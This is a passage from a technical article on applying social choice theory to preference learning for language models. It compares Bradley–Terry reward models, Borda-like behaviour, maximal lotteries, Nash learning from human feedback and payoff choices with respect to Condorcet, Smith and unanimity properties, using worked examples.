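On the four responses above, this gives the ranking a, b, c', c. The method satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks a response first if more than half of the annotators do, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose. For m responses it solves on the order of m² linear programs, which is practical for a small set. It needs only the unanimous pairs and which response the majority prefers in each pair, not anyone's full ranking.

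At least one θ must rank all the unanimous pairs correctly, or the first step leaves no θ to choose from. Such a θ exists if every annotator's ranking is linear, because any annotator's own weights rank those pairs correctly, but developers cannot easily check that assumption. The method also determines only the order of the responses. Many values of θ give the same order with different gaps between scores, and RLHF uses those gaps to set how much probability each response receives.

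Adding one desirable property can also remove another. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with voters. Its linear version fails unanimity but is separable, which means that if two groups each produce the same ranking, they also produce it when combined. Restricting this version to rankings that respect unanimity makes it lose separability.

### Larger reward models and more even data

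Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward models can also violate unanimity, even when the annotators' own preferences are linear. This holds for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. The proofs require a strictly convex loss that is bounded below and increasing at zero, which again includes the log loss. For polynomials of degree k, the construction uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses, or eight for quadratics. It places most of them so that only one polynomial achieves the best possible scores, then adds a near-copy of one response where that polynomial slopes against the annotators' unanimous preference.

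The proofs of these results fix the reward model first and then choose responses on which it fails, so they do not imply that a large reward model fails on a particular dataset. If the model is flexible enough to give every response in the data its ideal score, the Borda argument applies and unanimity holds on that data. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to transformers of fixed size, the kind of network behind current language models.

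They also show that developers can restore unanimity for linear rewards by changing the data. Unanimity is guaranteed if the comparison arrows all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, and at least two annotators have different directions. The guarantee covers all possible responses, including those absent from the data.

This follows from a reflection argument. With such even data, each annotator's loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that annotator's arrow, and a smaller angle gives a lower loss. Suppose every annotator favours a direction x but θ points away from it. Reflecting θ in the plane perpendicular to x keeps its length and reduces its angle to every annotator's arrow. This lowers every annotator's loss, so the original θ could not have been the minimum.

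Developers can equalise the lengths by dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss. Covering the directions evenly is much harder in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, although reweighting the data or collecting new comparisons might reduce the imbalance. Hollender and Kraiczy show with a two-dimensional counterexample that covering the directions evenly is not enough if the lengths differ.

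Pairwise majority consistency still fails with perfectly even data, but it may be a poor goal here. If two groups favour different directions, this property requires the reward to jump from one direction to the other when the majority changes from one group to the other. A developer may prefer a compromise that shifts gradually with the groups' sizes.

Hollender and Kraiczy also suggest treating written principles as the voters. Many annotators rarely all agree on a pair of responses, but full agreement is more common among three principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A reward model that scores the less helpful and more harmful of two responses higher is clearly wrong.

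### How far linear rewards fall short

Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as given and measure how much a linear reward must bend to satisfy the axioms. They add a separate adjustment, or slack, to each response's score:

r(y) = θ · x_y + s_y.

A linear program finds the smallest total slack, Σ|s_y|, for which each majority-preferred response scores at least a margin η above its rival. Each component of θ must lie between −1 and 1. If the majority preferences form cycles, the method drops some of those preferences, but never a unanimous one. The adjusted reward satisfies unanimity, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency on any dataset, including those where leximax Copeland has no solution.

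With m responses, the total slack is at most about ηm²/4, and some datasets need at least half that much. The upper bound is little reassurance about linear rewards, because setting θ to zero and letting the slack alone produce the ranking is enough to reach it.

Slack also can't help score new responses, because the program computes it only for responses in the data. A second program therefore adds a penalty for each pair where the linear part alone falls short of the margin η. This penalty is a hinge loss on majority labels, so the theorem about majority-only methods still applies, and the linear part can violate unanimity on some datasets.

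Nasipuri and colleagues tested the linear parts on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. For each question, five people had ranked four AI-written statements. Each trial used 500 questions, or 2,000 statements, with 768 features per statement. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each reward put in the wrong order.

| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
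|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51 | 2.24 | 22.71 |
| Least slack | 1.59 | 0.65 | 1.91 |
| Least slack with penalty | 1.39 | 0.44 | 1.72 |

The percentages imply that all five people agreed on about a quarter of the pairs. Ordinary fitting reversed about one in 45 of those pairs, so the failure is uncommon in this dataset. Most of the improvement comes from pairs on which people disagreed.

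The comparison favours the new methods in two ways. First, they fit the majority's preference in each pair, whereas the Bradley–Terry model fits the share of people who hold each preference. Second, the percentages measure agreement with the same preferences used for fitting. With 768 weights and roughly 3,000 pairs, a close fit may not carry over to new statements.

### More features and the cost of cycles

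Adding features lets a linear reward produce more rankings. Nasipuri and colleagues show that with d features, it can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses if their feature vectors are in general position, meaning that no accidental alignment among the vectors links the responses' scores. Enough features can therefore prevent the unanimity failure on a fixed set of responses, but they cannot make circular preferences fit a single score.

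Dong and colleagues give an exact formula for the two-part split of the log loss described in the previous section. Let p̃(y, y') be the average share over all pairs of responses that the features cannot distinguish from y and y'. The loss above the unavoidable minimum is then exactly

E[KL(P ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y')))].

The first term is the loss from merging responses, and the second is the remaining misfit.

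Their example has three responses in a cycle, each beating the next with a share of 2/3. The responses have two binary features, (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). A reward model that uses only the first feature must give the first and third responses the same score. Averaged over responses with the same first feature, the shares are all 1/2, so the cycle disappears and the entire excess loss, about 0.057 per comparison, is in the first term. With both features, the model can distinguish all three responses, but equal scores still minimize its loss. The excess loss is again about 0.057, but it is all in the second term.

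The extra feature in this example only reveals the cycle, and neither helps nor hurts. Dong and colleagues also ask whether training the features and the reward together finds a good balance. In their model, each round shifts the responses toward those with high rewards and then refits. They find no guarantee that either problem shrinks, and the process can settle only when all the remaining responses have the same reward, so that the reward model no longer ranks them.

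## Choosing a distribution that no rival beats

When preferences form a cycle, a majority prefers some other answer to any single answer a policy gives. If a policy always gives Ana, Bob and Carla red, two of them would rather have green, and the same problem arises if it always gives green or blue. A policy that gives each colour a third of the time avoids this, because its answers win half of all comparisons with any fixed colour. Some researchers argue that training should aim for such a distribution, called a maximal lottery, instead of using a reward score.

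### A game between two policies

The margin M(y, y') is P(y ≻ y') minus P(y' ≻ y). A distribution p over responses is a maximal lottery if

Σ p(y) · M(y, y') ≥ 0 for every response y',

where the sum runs over y. People then prefer a response drawn from p to the fixed response y' at least as often as the reverse. A rival policy only mixes such fixed responses, so no rival policy beats p on average either.

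A maximal lottery is an optimal strategy in a two-player game. The players choose distributions p and q, and the first receives the average margin of p's responses over q's. The game is zero-sum, since one player gains what the other loses, and symmetric, since both have the same options and M(y, y') = −M(y', y). John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that the most the first player can guarantee equals the least to which the second can hold them. That amount is zero, because either player can limit the other to zero by copying their distribution. Some p therefore guarantees at least zero against every q, so a maximal lottery always exists. If both players use one, neither can gain by changing alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

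Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a policy toward this equilibrium. Munos and colleagues state the objective as

π* = arg max_π min_π' P(π ≻ π'),

where P(π ≻ π') is the probability that a random person prefers a response from π to one from π'. Each share P(y ≻ y') equals (1 + M(y, y'))/2, so this game has the same solutions as the margin game, and the guaranteed level is one half instead of zero.

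The objective averages over prompts. A policy that could treat every prompt separately would reach a maximal lottery on each one. But a real language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so it might lose to a rival on some prompts and offset those losses by winning on others.

Researchers in several fields arrived at this idea separately. Germain Kreweras published a version in 1965 that used only the direction of each majority, and Peter Fishburn proposed the version with margins in 1984. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) reached it through the dueling bandit problem in machine learning, in which a learner repeatedly picks two actions and sees only which one wins. For example, a search engine might mix the results of two ranking methods and observe how the user responds. Most earlier algorithms assumed that some action beats all the others.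 Dudík and colleagues wanted a solution that exists without that assumption, and called it a von Neumann winner. Munos and colleagues then applied the same idea to language models.

### A cycle with unequal margins

The three colours form a perfectly even cycle, so an even split is the obvious answer. Most cycles are uneven. Suppose that three responses have these shares:

| Comparison | Share preferring the first | Margin |
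|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B against C | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C against A | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Let a, b and c be the probabilities in the maximal lottery. All three must be positive, and the lottery must exactly tie with each response. (Its margin against itself is zero, and that zero is a weighted average of its three margins against A, B and C, none of which is negative.) This gives

- against A: 0.4c − 0.8b = 0
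- against B: 0.8a − 0.2c = 0
- against C: 0.2b − 0.4a = 0

so b = 2a and c = 4a. The lottery is 1/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 4/7 for C. In any cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

The lottery gives A the smallest probability even though A has the largest single win. Against a rival that always answers B, A wins by 0.8 and C loses by only 0.2, so one part of A is enough to offset four parts of C. Adding more A would help a rival that always answers C, because C beats A by 0.4.

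The Borda count gives nearly the opposite result. A's shares add up to 1.2, C's to 1.1 and B's to 0.7, so a fitted reward model ranks A first. With a weak KL penalty, the trained policy would almost always answer A, even though 70% of people prefer C to A.

These shares could not come from a population in which everyone has a consistent ranking. Anyone with a ranking agrees with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so the three shares could add up to at most 2, and here they add up to 2.2. At least a fifth of the people must therefore have circular preferences. Halving the margins gives shares of 0.7, 0.55 and 0.6, which people with consistent rankings can produce. The lottery stays the same because it depends only on the ratios between the margins.

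The lottery in a cycle also changes smoothly as the population changes. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one type of person prefers y₂ to y₁, a second prefers y₁ to y₃, and a third prefers y₃ to y₂. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the lottery gives y₁ and y₂ 35% each and y₃ 30%. If the shares change to 36%, 32% and 32%, it gives y₁ and y₂ 32% each and y₃ 36%. A fitted reward ranks y₁ first in the first population and y₂ first in the second, so a policy that follows the reward closely switches from y₁ to y₂.

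Munos and colleagues conclude that the lottery fits the diversity of preferences better than a single answer. The percentages match the sizes of the groups, but each response's probability equals the size of the one group that has no opinion about it, so the lottery is not proportional representation. For example, y₃ gets 30% because 30% of people prefer y₂ to y₁ and have no opinion about y₃.

### Condorcet and Smith consistency

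A maximal lottery gives probability only to members of the Smith set. To prove this, suppose that a maximal lottery p gives some probability to responses outside the Smith set S. If p gives S no probability, any member of S beats everything that p produces, so p is not maximal. Otherwise, let q be p restricted to S and rescaled to sum to 1. When p's response falls inside S, it has the same distribution as q's response, so the margin averages zero. When p's response falls outside S, it loses to every response that q can produce. The overall margin is therefore negative, so q beats p and p is not maximal.

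Condorcet consistency follows because the Smith set contains only the Condorcet winner when there is one. For the five voters who rank red, blue and green, the lottery gives blue a probability of 1.

The lottery also respects unanimity, which restricted reward models can violate. Suppose everyone ranks the responses and prefers y to y'. Then y does at least as well as y' against every response and beats y' itself. If a lottery gave y' any probability, moving that probability to y would produce a distribution that beats the lottery.

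Liu and colleagues prove that, if no two responses tie, the equilibrium is a single response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise at least three responses have positive probability, because a rival could beat a mixture of two by always giving the one that most people prefer. Liu and colleagues describe this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. But a response that 51% of people prefer to every other is a Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium always gives it and the other 49% never get the responses they prefer. Giving those people their preferred responses some of the time requires a different target.

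Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that the Smith set matters even if none of the millions of possible responses beats all the rest. There may be no summary of the French Revolution that beats every other, but a group of good summaries may beat everything outside the group, and any of them would do. This argument works only if the Smith set is selective. A long cycle can include both good and bad responses, and Smith consistency then excludes very little.

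The lottery can still be more selective than the Smith set. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, give an example in which 100 delegates choose among four budget proposals:

| Delegates | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | A, B, C, D |
| 20 | B, A, C, D |
| 45 | C, A, D, B |
| 10 | D, B, C, A |

A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 55 to 45, and C beats A by 55 to 45. D loses to both A and C by 90 to 10, but it beats B by 55 to 45, so all four proposals belong to the Smith set. The maximal lottery assigns probability 1/6 to A, 1/6 to B, 2/3 to C and 0 to D.

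### Merged electorates and copied responses

Many voting rules are Condorcet-consistent. The case for maximal lotteries in particular rests on how they behave when the voters or the options change.

Population consistency requires that if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the two groups together choose it as well. For example, if a developer collects comparisons in two countries and the same policy is best for each, pooling the data should not make a different policy the only best one. Maximal lotteries satisfy this condition because margins, counted in voters, add across groups. If the lottery p has no negative average margin in either country, it has none in the pooled data.

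Cloning consistency and composition consistency concern options that are clones of each other. Responses are clones if everyone ranks them together, with no other response in between. Cloning consistency, which is Tideman's independence of clones applied to probabilities, requires that adding clones of one response leave the probabilities of all the others unchanged. Composition consistency also requires the clones to divide their joint probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options.

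Suppose that C in the example above comes in three versions, which beat one another in a cycle by equal margins. A still gets 1/7 and B 2/7, and each version of C gets a third of the remaining 4/7. If a majority prefers one version to each of the others, that version gets the whole 4/7. If the versions are exact copies, any division of the 4/7 among them gives a maximal lottery. For the descriptions of Paris in the previous section, the lottery gives romance 42%, art 15% and food 42%. Adding a copy of the food description only splits food's 42%, but it moved the highest fitted reward from romance to art.

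*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proves that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting rule that satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. No rule without probabilities can satisfy both. The theorem also assumes milder conditions, for example that a rule returns several lotteries only in rare cases and that a lone voter choosing between two options gets the one they prefer.

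This result bears on the old dispute between Borda's and Condorcet's followers. Theorists have treated population consistency as the defining strength of the Borda count. It conflicts with Condorcet consistency in voting rules that don't use probabilities, but maximal lotteries have both properties.

The original proof described a population only by the fraction of people holding each ranking, and allowed only rational probabilities. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the theorem to finite numbers of voters and all real probabilities, using a weaker continuity condition. It also shows that neither of the two main conditions can be dropped. Cubing every margin before solving the game preserves composition consistency but breaks population consistency. Each margin keeps its sign, but C's probability in the cycle of A, B and C would rise from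 57% to 88%, so the choice of payoff matters.

Picking a random person and adopting their favourite satisfies population consistency and cloning consistency but breaks composition consistency. Suppose half the people rank a, b, b' and the other half rank b', b, a. The random-person rule gives a and b' probability one half each and never returns b. Composition consistency would require it to give b and b' a quarter each, because the population splits evenly between those two. The people who rank b above b' are exactly those who prefer a to both, yet their opinion would count fully in the split between b and b'. Composition consistency is therefore open to dispute, and this theorem gives a reader who rejects it no reason to prefer maximal lotteries to the random-person rule.

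The theorem also assumes infinitely many possible options, but there are only finitely many responses up to a fixed length. Brandl and Brandt construct other rules that pass both tests when the number of possible options is finite. They add that the lotteries these rules return must still be approximately maximal, so this gap matters little in practice.

Even a reader who accepts the axioms may dislike leaving an answer to chance. Brandl and colleagues acknowledge that a lottery would be very controversial in a presidential election, but find it more suitable for small, frequently repeated decisions, such as where colleagues have lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next. They also cite simulations with up to 30 options, in which maximal lotteries gave positive probability to fewer than four options on average. A language model's situation resembles the repeated case because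 it answers similar prompts many times, but an individual user may see only one of those answers.

### Which irrelevant alternatives are irrelevant

Maura-Rivero and colleagues list independence of irrelevant alternatives among the advantages of maximal lotteries, but in its everyday sense this property fails. When only A and B are available, A wins 90% of comparisons and the lottery gives it a probability of 1. When C is added, the lottery gives A a probability of 1/7 and B 2/7, so B is now twice as likely as A, although nobody has changed their mind about the two.

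The lottery does have the narrower guarantee that removing a response with zero probability leaves it unchanged, because it still meets its condition against every remaining response. For example, the delegates' lottery is the same without proposal D, as is the five voters' lottery without green.

The stronger claim comes from a theorem in the paper with the four budgets. Brandl and Brandt study how a group should compare lotteries, whereas Arrow studied how it should rank single options. They require the group's preference between any two lotteries over A and B to depend only on how individuals compare such lotteries. The example meets this condition because the group still prefers A to B after C is added. Only one rule satisfies both this condition and unanimity while treating all voters alike, and it ranks the maximal lottery highest.

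The theorem avoids Arrow's impossibility result by letting the group's preferences be circular and by assuming that each person prefers the lottery more likely to return the better option in a direct comparison. Under that assumption, someone who ranks A, B, C must prefer a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C to a certain B, even if C would be a disaster. The impossibility returns with four or more options under the usual economic assumption that people weigh outcomes by how much they value them.

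The name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" has a third meaning. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that other researchers describe standard RLHF as satisfying it. Those researchers mean that, in the Bradley–Terry model, the ratio between two options' choice probabilities does not depend on which other options are available.

### Why near-duplicates can still matter

Exact copies of an answer don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues warn that a near-copy can. The change can take two forms, one of which is mostly harmless. If 50.1% of people prefer a reworded C to the original, and the two do equally well against A and B, the new version gets all of C's 4/7 probability and the original gets zero. The policy still gives the same substantive answer as often as before.

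The other form occurs in close contests. Suppose that 50.1% of people prefer A to B, so the lottery gives A a probability of 1. Someone adds B', a slightly better wording of B that changes the minds of one person in 500. Now 50.1% of people prefer B' to A, and if a majority also prefers B' to B, the lottery moves entirely from A to B'. However close the two wordings are, this can happen if the contest is close enough. But if the original lottery is unique, the effect on the other responses disappears as the copy gets closer to the original.

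The sensitivity comes from majority rule, which must switch between 49.9% and 50.1%. Near-copies make the problem worse because a model can produce thousands of rewordings, and one of them may cross 50%. Rewordings that are no better than the original do no harm. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) proves this for robust lotteries, which do as well as possible against the worst of several margin matrices. If an existing response does at least as well as an added one against every option, moving the added response's probability to the existing one gives a robust lottery for the original options. With a single matrix, the result applies to ordinary maximal lotteries.

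### Training a small model on three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether training can reach these lotteries in practice. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to name its favourite colour. For each simulated population, they generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and one person and recording which colour that person preferred.

One copy of the model was trained with standard RLHF, using another copy as the reward model. A third copy was trained by self-play. In each round it produced several answers, and each answer's reward was the share of people who preferred it to another answer, averaged over the other answers.

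| Population | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Five voters, three colours | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same voters without green | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Ana, Bob and Carla | Green, always | Each colour about a third of the time |

All six outcomes agree with the theory. Standard RLHF followed the Borda count in the first two cases. In the third, where all colours should get the same reward, it picked one arbitrarily.

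The result shows that self-play can find the lottery when the preferences are known, but it is weaker evidence about language models in ordinary use. The method looked up the shares directly in the dataset, so it never had to learn a preference model or judge an unfamiliar response. Any answer outside the dataset automatically lost to the listed colours. The experimenters used no KL penalty and made 10% of each self-play batch an even sample of the three colours. In ordinary use, a model has to find good responses among a vast number of candidates, many of them near-copies.

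The tests of independence and cycles were also fairly easy. Blue is the Condorcet winner with or without green, so the second case adds little to the first. In the third case the correct lottery is an even split, but the even samples and a training bonus for varied answers both push the model toward an even split too. Those two influences cannot have been very strong, because the model still learned to answer blue in the first two cases. An uneven cycle would be a better test. If the model learned to give A, B and C with probabilities near 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, a push toward variety alone could not explain the result.

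### Indifference and ties

The argument so far assumes that everyone prefers one of the two responses. Suppose that 10% of people prefer a to b, 5% prefer b to a, and 85% are indifferent. Then a's margin over b is 0.05, so the maximal lottery always gives a. If the payoff counted only strict preferences, the two shares would no longer add up to 1, and a response compared with itself would score zero. The policy with the best guaranteed payoff would then give a one third of the time and b two thirds, even though more people prefer a.

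Maura-Rivero and colleagues avoid this by counting each indifferent person as half a vote for each response:

P(a ≻ b) + ½ P(a ∼ b),

where P(a ∼ b) is the share of people who are indifferent. They prove that the best policy under this payoff is a maximal lottery. In the example, a scores 0.525 and b scores 0.475.

Most datasets force annotators to choose, so developers do not know who was indifferent. The correction happens automatically if indifferent annotators choose at random, since half of the 85% will pick a, but it fails if they tend to pick whichever response they see first. Developers can reduce this bias by showing the responses in random order.

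If two responses each win half of the comparisons between them, every division of probability between them is a maximal lottery. Always choosing a response that ties with some others and loses to none is also a maximal lottery, although that response is not a Condorcet winner. If everyone has a strict ranking and the number of voters is odd, there is only one maximal lottery. With an even number there may be several, but Brandl and Brandt note that adding any one voter leaves exactly one.

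## Which payoffs preserve Condorcet and Smith consistency

In the game behind Nash learning from human feedback, a policy that answers y against a rival's y' receives a payoff equal to the share of people who prefer y. A developer could instead use the log-odds of winning, or give every majority win the same payoff, however narrow. Shi and colleagues work out which payoffs keep the game Condorcet-consistent and Smith-consistent. Many do, but they produce different policies, and payoffs other than the raw share can break population consistency.

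### A game with any payoff

Let Ψ be a function that assigns a number to every share t from 0 to 1. The general game is

max_π min_π' E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y'))],

where the first player draws y from π and the second draws y' from π'. NLHF is the case Ψ(t) = t. Adding a constant to Ψ, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the solution unchanged.

The game with raw shares is symmetric, but other payoffs can break this symmetry. If Ψ(t) = t² and 90% of people prefer A to B, the first player receives 0.81 for answering A against B and 0.01 for answering B against A, an average of 0.41. When both players give the same answer, the first player receives 0.25. The first player therefore does better, on average, when the two answers differ. In such a game the two players may have different best policies, and Shi and colleagues take the first player's policy as the result of training.

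Shi and colleagues assume finitely many responses, no ties between different responses and no KL penalty. Limiting response length makes the number of responses finite, and ties cannot occur if an odd number of people must each choose between the two responses. The assumption of no KL penalty is the least realistic, since developers nearly always use one, and Shi and colleagues leave open whether their results hold with a penalty.

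### The forerunner with a fixed opponent

The idea of transforming the preference share comes from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Their objective, ΨPO, looks for the policy that maximises

E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y'))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y is drawn from the policy π, and y' is drawn from a fixed distribution μ, the policy that generated the responses in the comparison data. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. The optimal policy gives each response y a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(g(y)/τ), where g(y) is the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) over y' drawn from μ.

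ΨPO with the raw share is IPO. With the log-odds, Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)), it has the same solution as RLHF and DPO if the Bradley–Terry model holds, because the log-odds of y over y' then equal r(y) − r(y'). Averaging over y' drawn from μ gives r(y) minus a constant that is the same for every y, so maximising the average log-odds is the same as maximising the reward.

With the same substitution in the game, if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the first player's expected payoff is the average reward of π minus the average reward of π'. The opponent's choice has no effect on which π is best, so the first player maximises the reward. For this reason Shi and colleagues describe the log-odds game as a natural generalisation of RLHF to preferences that do not fit the model.

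ΨPO and the game give different results when the preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. In the earlier cycle, 90% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. If μ produces the three responses equally often and the KL penalty is weak, ΨPO almost always answers A, as standard RLHF does, whether the payoff is the raw share or the log-odds. In the game, an opponent could beat this policy by always answering C.

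ΨPO can be Condorcet consistent even with a fixed opponent. If Ψ is 1 for a majority win, 1/2 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and μ is uniform, then g(y) depends only on how many majority comparisons y wins or ties. With a very weak KL penalty, ΨPO then follows the Copeland rule, which selects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

### Three conditions

Shi and colleagues characterise the payoffs that give the game each of three properties:

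| Property | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2 |
| Condorcet consistency, and more than one response whenever there is no Condorcet winner | The condition above, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for every t |
| Smith consistency | Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t |

Each condition is both necessary and sufficient, although the second and third results also assume that Ψ is continuous at 1/2. A few payoffs show that the properties differ:

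| Payoff | Condorcet-consistent | Mixes when there is no Condorcet winner | Smith-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(t, 1/2), which penalises losses but does not reward wins | Yes | No | No |
| t² | Yes | Yes | No |
| t, or log-odds | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Condorcet consistency requires only that a win never gives a lower payoff than a tie and that a loss always does. Ψ can still rise and fall above 1/2. Suppose that y₁ is the Condorcet winner. A first player who always answers y₁ gets at least Ψ(1/2) against every opponent, because y₁ beats every other answer and ties with itself. If a policy sometimes gives another answer, its average payoff against an opponent who always answers y₁ is below Ψ(1/2), because each of those other answers loses to y₁. Always answering y₁ is therefore the only solution.

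The condition differs for wins and losses because only the payoffs for losses have to distinguish y₁ from its rivals. If a loss with share 0.4 had the same payoff as a tie, then with two responses whose shares are 0.6 and 0.4, always giving the less popular one would guarantee the same payoff as always giving the winner. A win's payoff can be no higher than a tie's without causing this problem.

Shi and colleagues see this as evidence that the game tolerates errors in a learned preference model. They treat the model's estimate as Ψ applied to the true share, and conclude that Condorcet consistency holds if the model gets the direction of every majority right and rates each response as even with itself. The proof uses only comparisons that involve the Condorcet winner, so only those need to meet these conditions. But a model is likely to get the direction wrong in a close contest. If 51% of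 people prefer the Condorcet winner to some rival, underestimating that share by two percentage points is enough to remove the guarantee.

### Mixing when there is no winner

Without a Condorcet winner, the second condition in the table ensures that the first player mixes. This follows from an argument about copying.

Let the first player copy the opponent's best policy, q. Each pair of different responses then comes up equally often in both orders, so the first player's average payoff on that pair is [Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t)]/2. By the condition, this is at least Ψ(1/2), which is also the payoff when both players give the same response. Copying q therefore earns at least Ψ(1/2), so the value of the game is at least Ψ(1/2). Always giving a single response guarantees less than that, because some other response beats it, so no single response can be a solution.

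To see why the condition is necessary, consider four responses. The first three form a cycle in which each beats the next with 90% of the vote, and y₄ loses to each of them by 49% to 51%. Let the payoff be min(t, 1/2) − 1/2, so that wins and ties pay nothing and a loss costs its distance from an even split. The first player's payoffs are:

| First player's answer | Against y₁ | Against y₂ | Against y₃ | Against y₄ |
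|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 |
| y₂ | −0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₃ | 0 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| y₄ | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |

The first player never loses more than 0.01 by always answering y₄. Against an opponent who divides answers evenly among the three responses in the cycle, each of those responses loses 0.13 on average, so any policy that uses them does worse. The only solution is therefore to answer y₄ every time, which shows that a Condorcet-consistent method can return a response even when a majority prefers each of the others to it.

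The payoff fails because a heavy loss costs 0.40 and the matching win brings nothing, which makes the strongly contested responses in the cycle unattractive. More generally, the example works whenever

3Ψ(1 − t₂) ≥ Ψ(t₁) + Ψ(1 − t₁) + Ψ(1/2),

where t₁ is the majority within the cycle and t₂ is the majority against y₄. If Ψ(t₁) + Ψ(1 − t₁) is less than 2Ψ(1/2), the right-hand side is less than 3Ψ(1/2). One can then choose t₂ so close to 1/2 that the inequality holds, because continuity makes the cost of a very narrow loss almost zero.

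This last step fails without continuity. Suppose the payoff is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −2 for a loss. The payoffs for a win and a loss add up to −1, which violates the second and third conditions in the table. Yet Shi and colleagues prove that any payoff with one value for all wins and a lower value for all losses is Smith-consistent if the value for a tie lies strictly between them. In the example, y₄ now gets −2 against each response in the cycle, because a narrow loss counts as much as a large one. The responses in the cycle average −1/3 against an even mixture of themselves, so y₄ does worse against that mixture than they do.

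### Keeping to the Smith set

The four-response example also breaks Smith consistency, since y₄ lies outside the Smith set. The sum Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) therefore must not fall below 2Ψ(1/2). Shi and colleagues show that it must not exceed 2Ψ(1/2) either, using six responses arranged as two cycles of three. Every response in the top cycle beats every response in the bottom one, so the Smith set is the top cycle.

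Suppose the payoff is t², with majorities of 90% within each cycle and 51% for the top cycle over the bottom one. If both players choose evenly among the answers in the same cycle, the first player's average payoff is (0.81 + 0.01 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.36. It is only 0.26 when the first player answers from the top cycle and the opponent from the bottom, and 0.24 when they do the reverse. The first player therefore does better when both answer from the same cycle, and the opponent does better when they don't. If the first player always chose the top cycle, the opponent would always choose the bottom. The first player's best strategy is to give bottom-cycle answers 45% of the time, even though a majority prefers every top-cycle answer to every bottom-cycle answer.

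The payoff t² causes this problem even though it is smooth and increasing, because it rewards decisive contests in the bottom cycle as well as the top one.

When the sum equals 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, neither problem can arise. After subtracting Ψ(1/2), the payoff for a win is the negative of the payoff for the matching loss, so the game is symmetric. The previous section's proof that maximal lotteries stay within the Smith set used only this symmetry and the fact that every loss has a negative payoff, so it works for all such Ψ. Brandl and colleagues note that Fishburn's 1984 paper already allowed any odd function of the margin, meaning that reversing the margin reverses the sign of the payoff. Shi and colleagues add that no other payoffs continuous at 1/2 keep the game Smith-consistent.

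The equality also requires a learned preference model's estimates for the two orders of a pair to add up to 1, which some models in use do not guarantee.

### What the choice of payoff changes

Within the Smith-consistent family, the payoff still affects how often the policy gives each response. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the payoff between the other two. For A, B and C this gives:

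| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win or lose | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Raw share | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Log-odds | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Cubed margin | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.88 |

The log-odds payoff is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for A over B, 0.41 for B over C and 0.85 for C over A, so C receives 2.20/3.45, or 64%, of the weight. The more a payoff magnifies large majorities, the more weight goes to C, the response that is not in the most lopsided contest. A win-or-lose payoff does not depend on the size of each majority, so it gives all three responses equal weight.

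All four policies use all three responses, but with more responses the payoff can also determine which ones a policy uses. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60% to 40%. A fourth response, D, loses to A and C by 49% to 51% and beats B by 85% to 15%. All four belong to the Smith set. With a win-or-lose payoff, the policy gives A, B and C a third each and never gives D, because D loses to two of those three. With raw shares, D's narrow losses count for little and its large win over B counts for much more, so the policy gives C 76%, D 22%, B 2% and A nothing.

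A developer who requires Smith consistency therefore still has a substantial choice of payoffs. Smith consistency also does not guarantee proportionality, since a Condorcet winner gets all the probability under every payoff in the family. Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth Ψ lets the game reproduce a policy that matches people's preferences proportionally.

### Log-odds near unanimity

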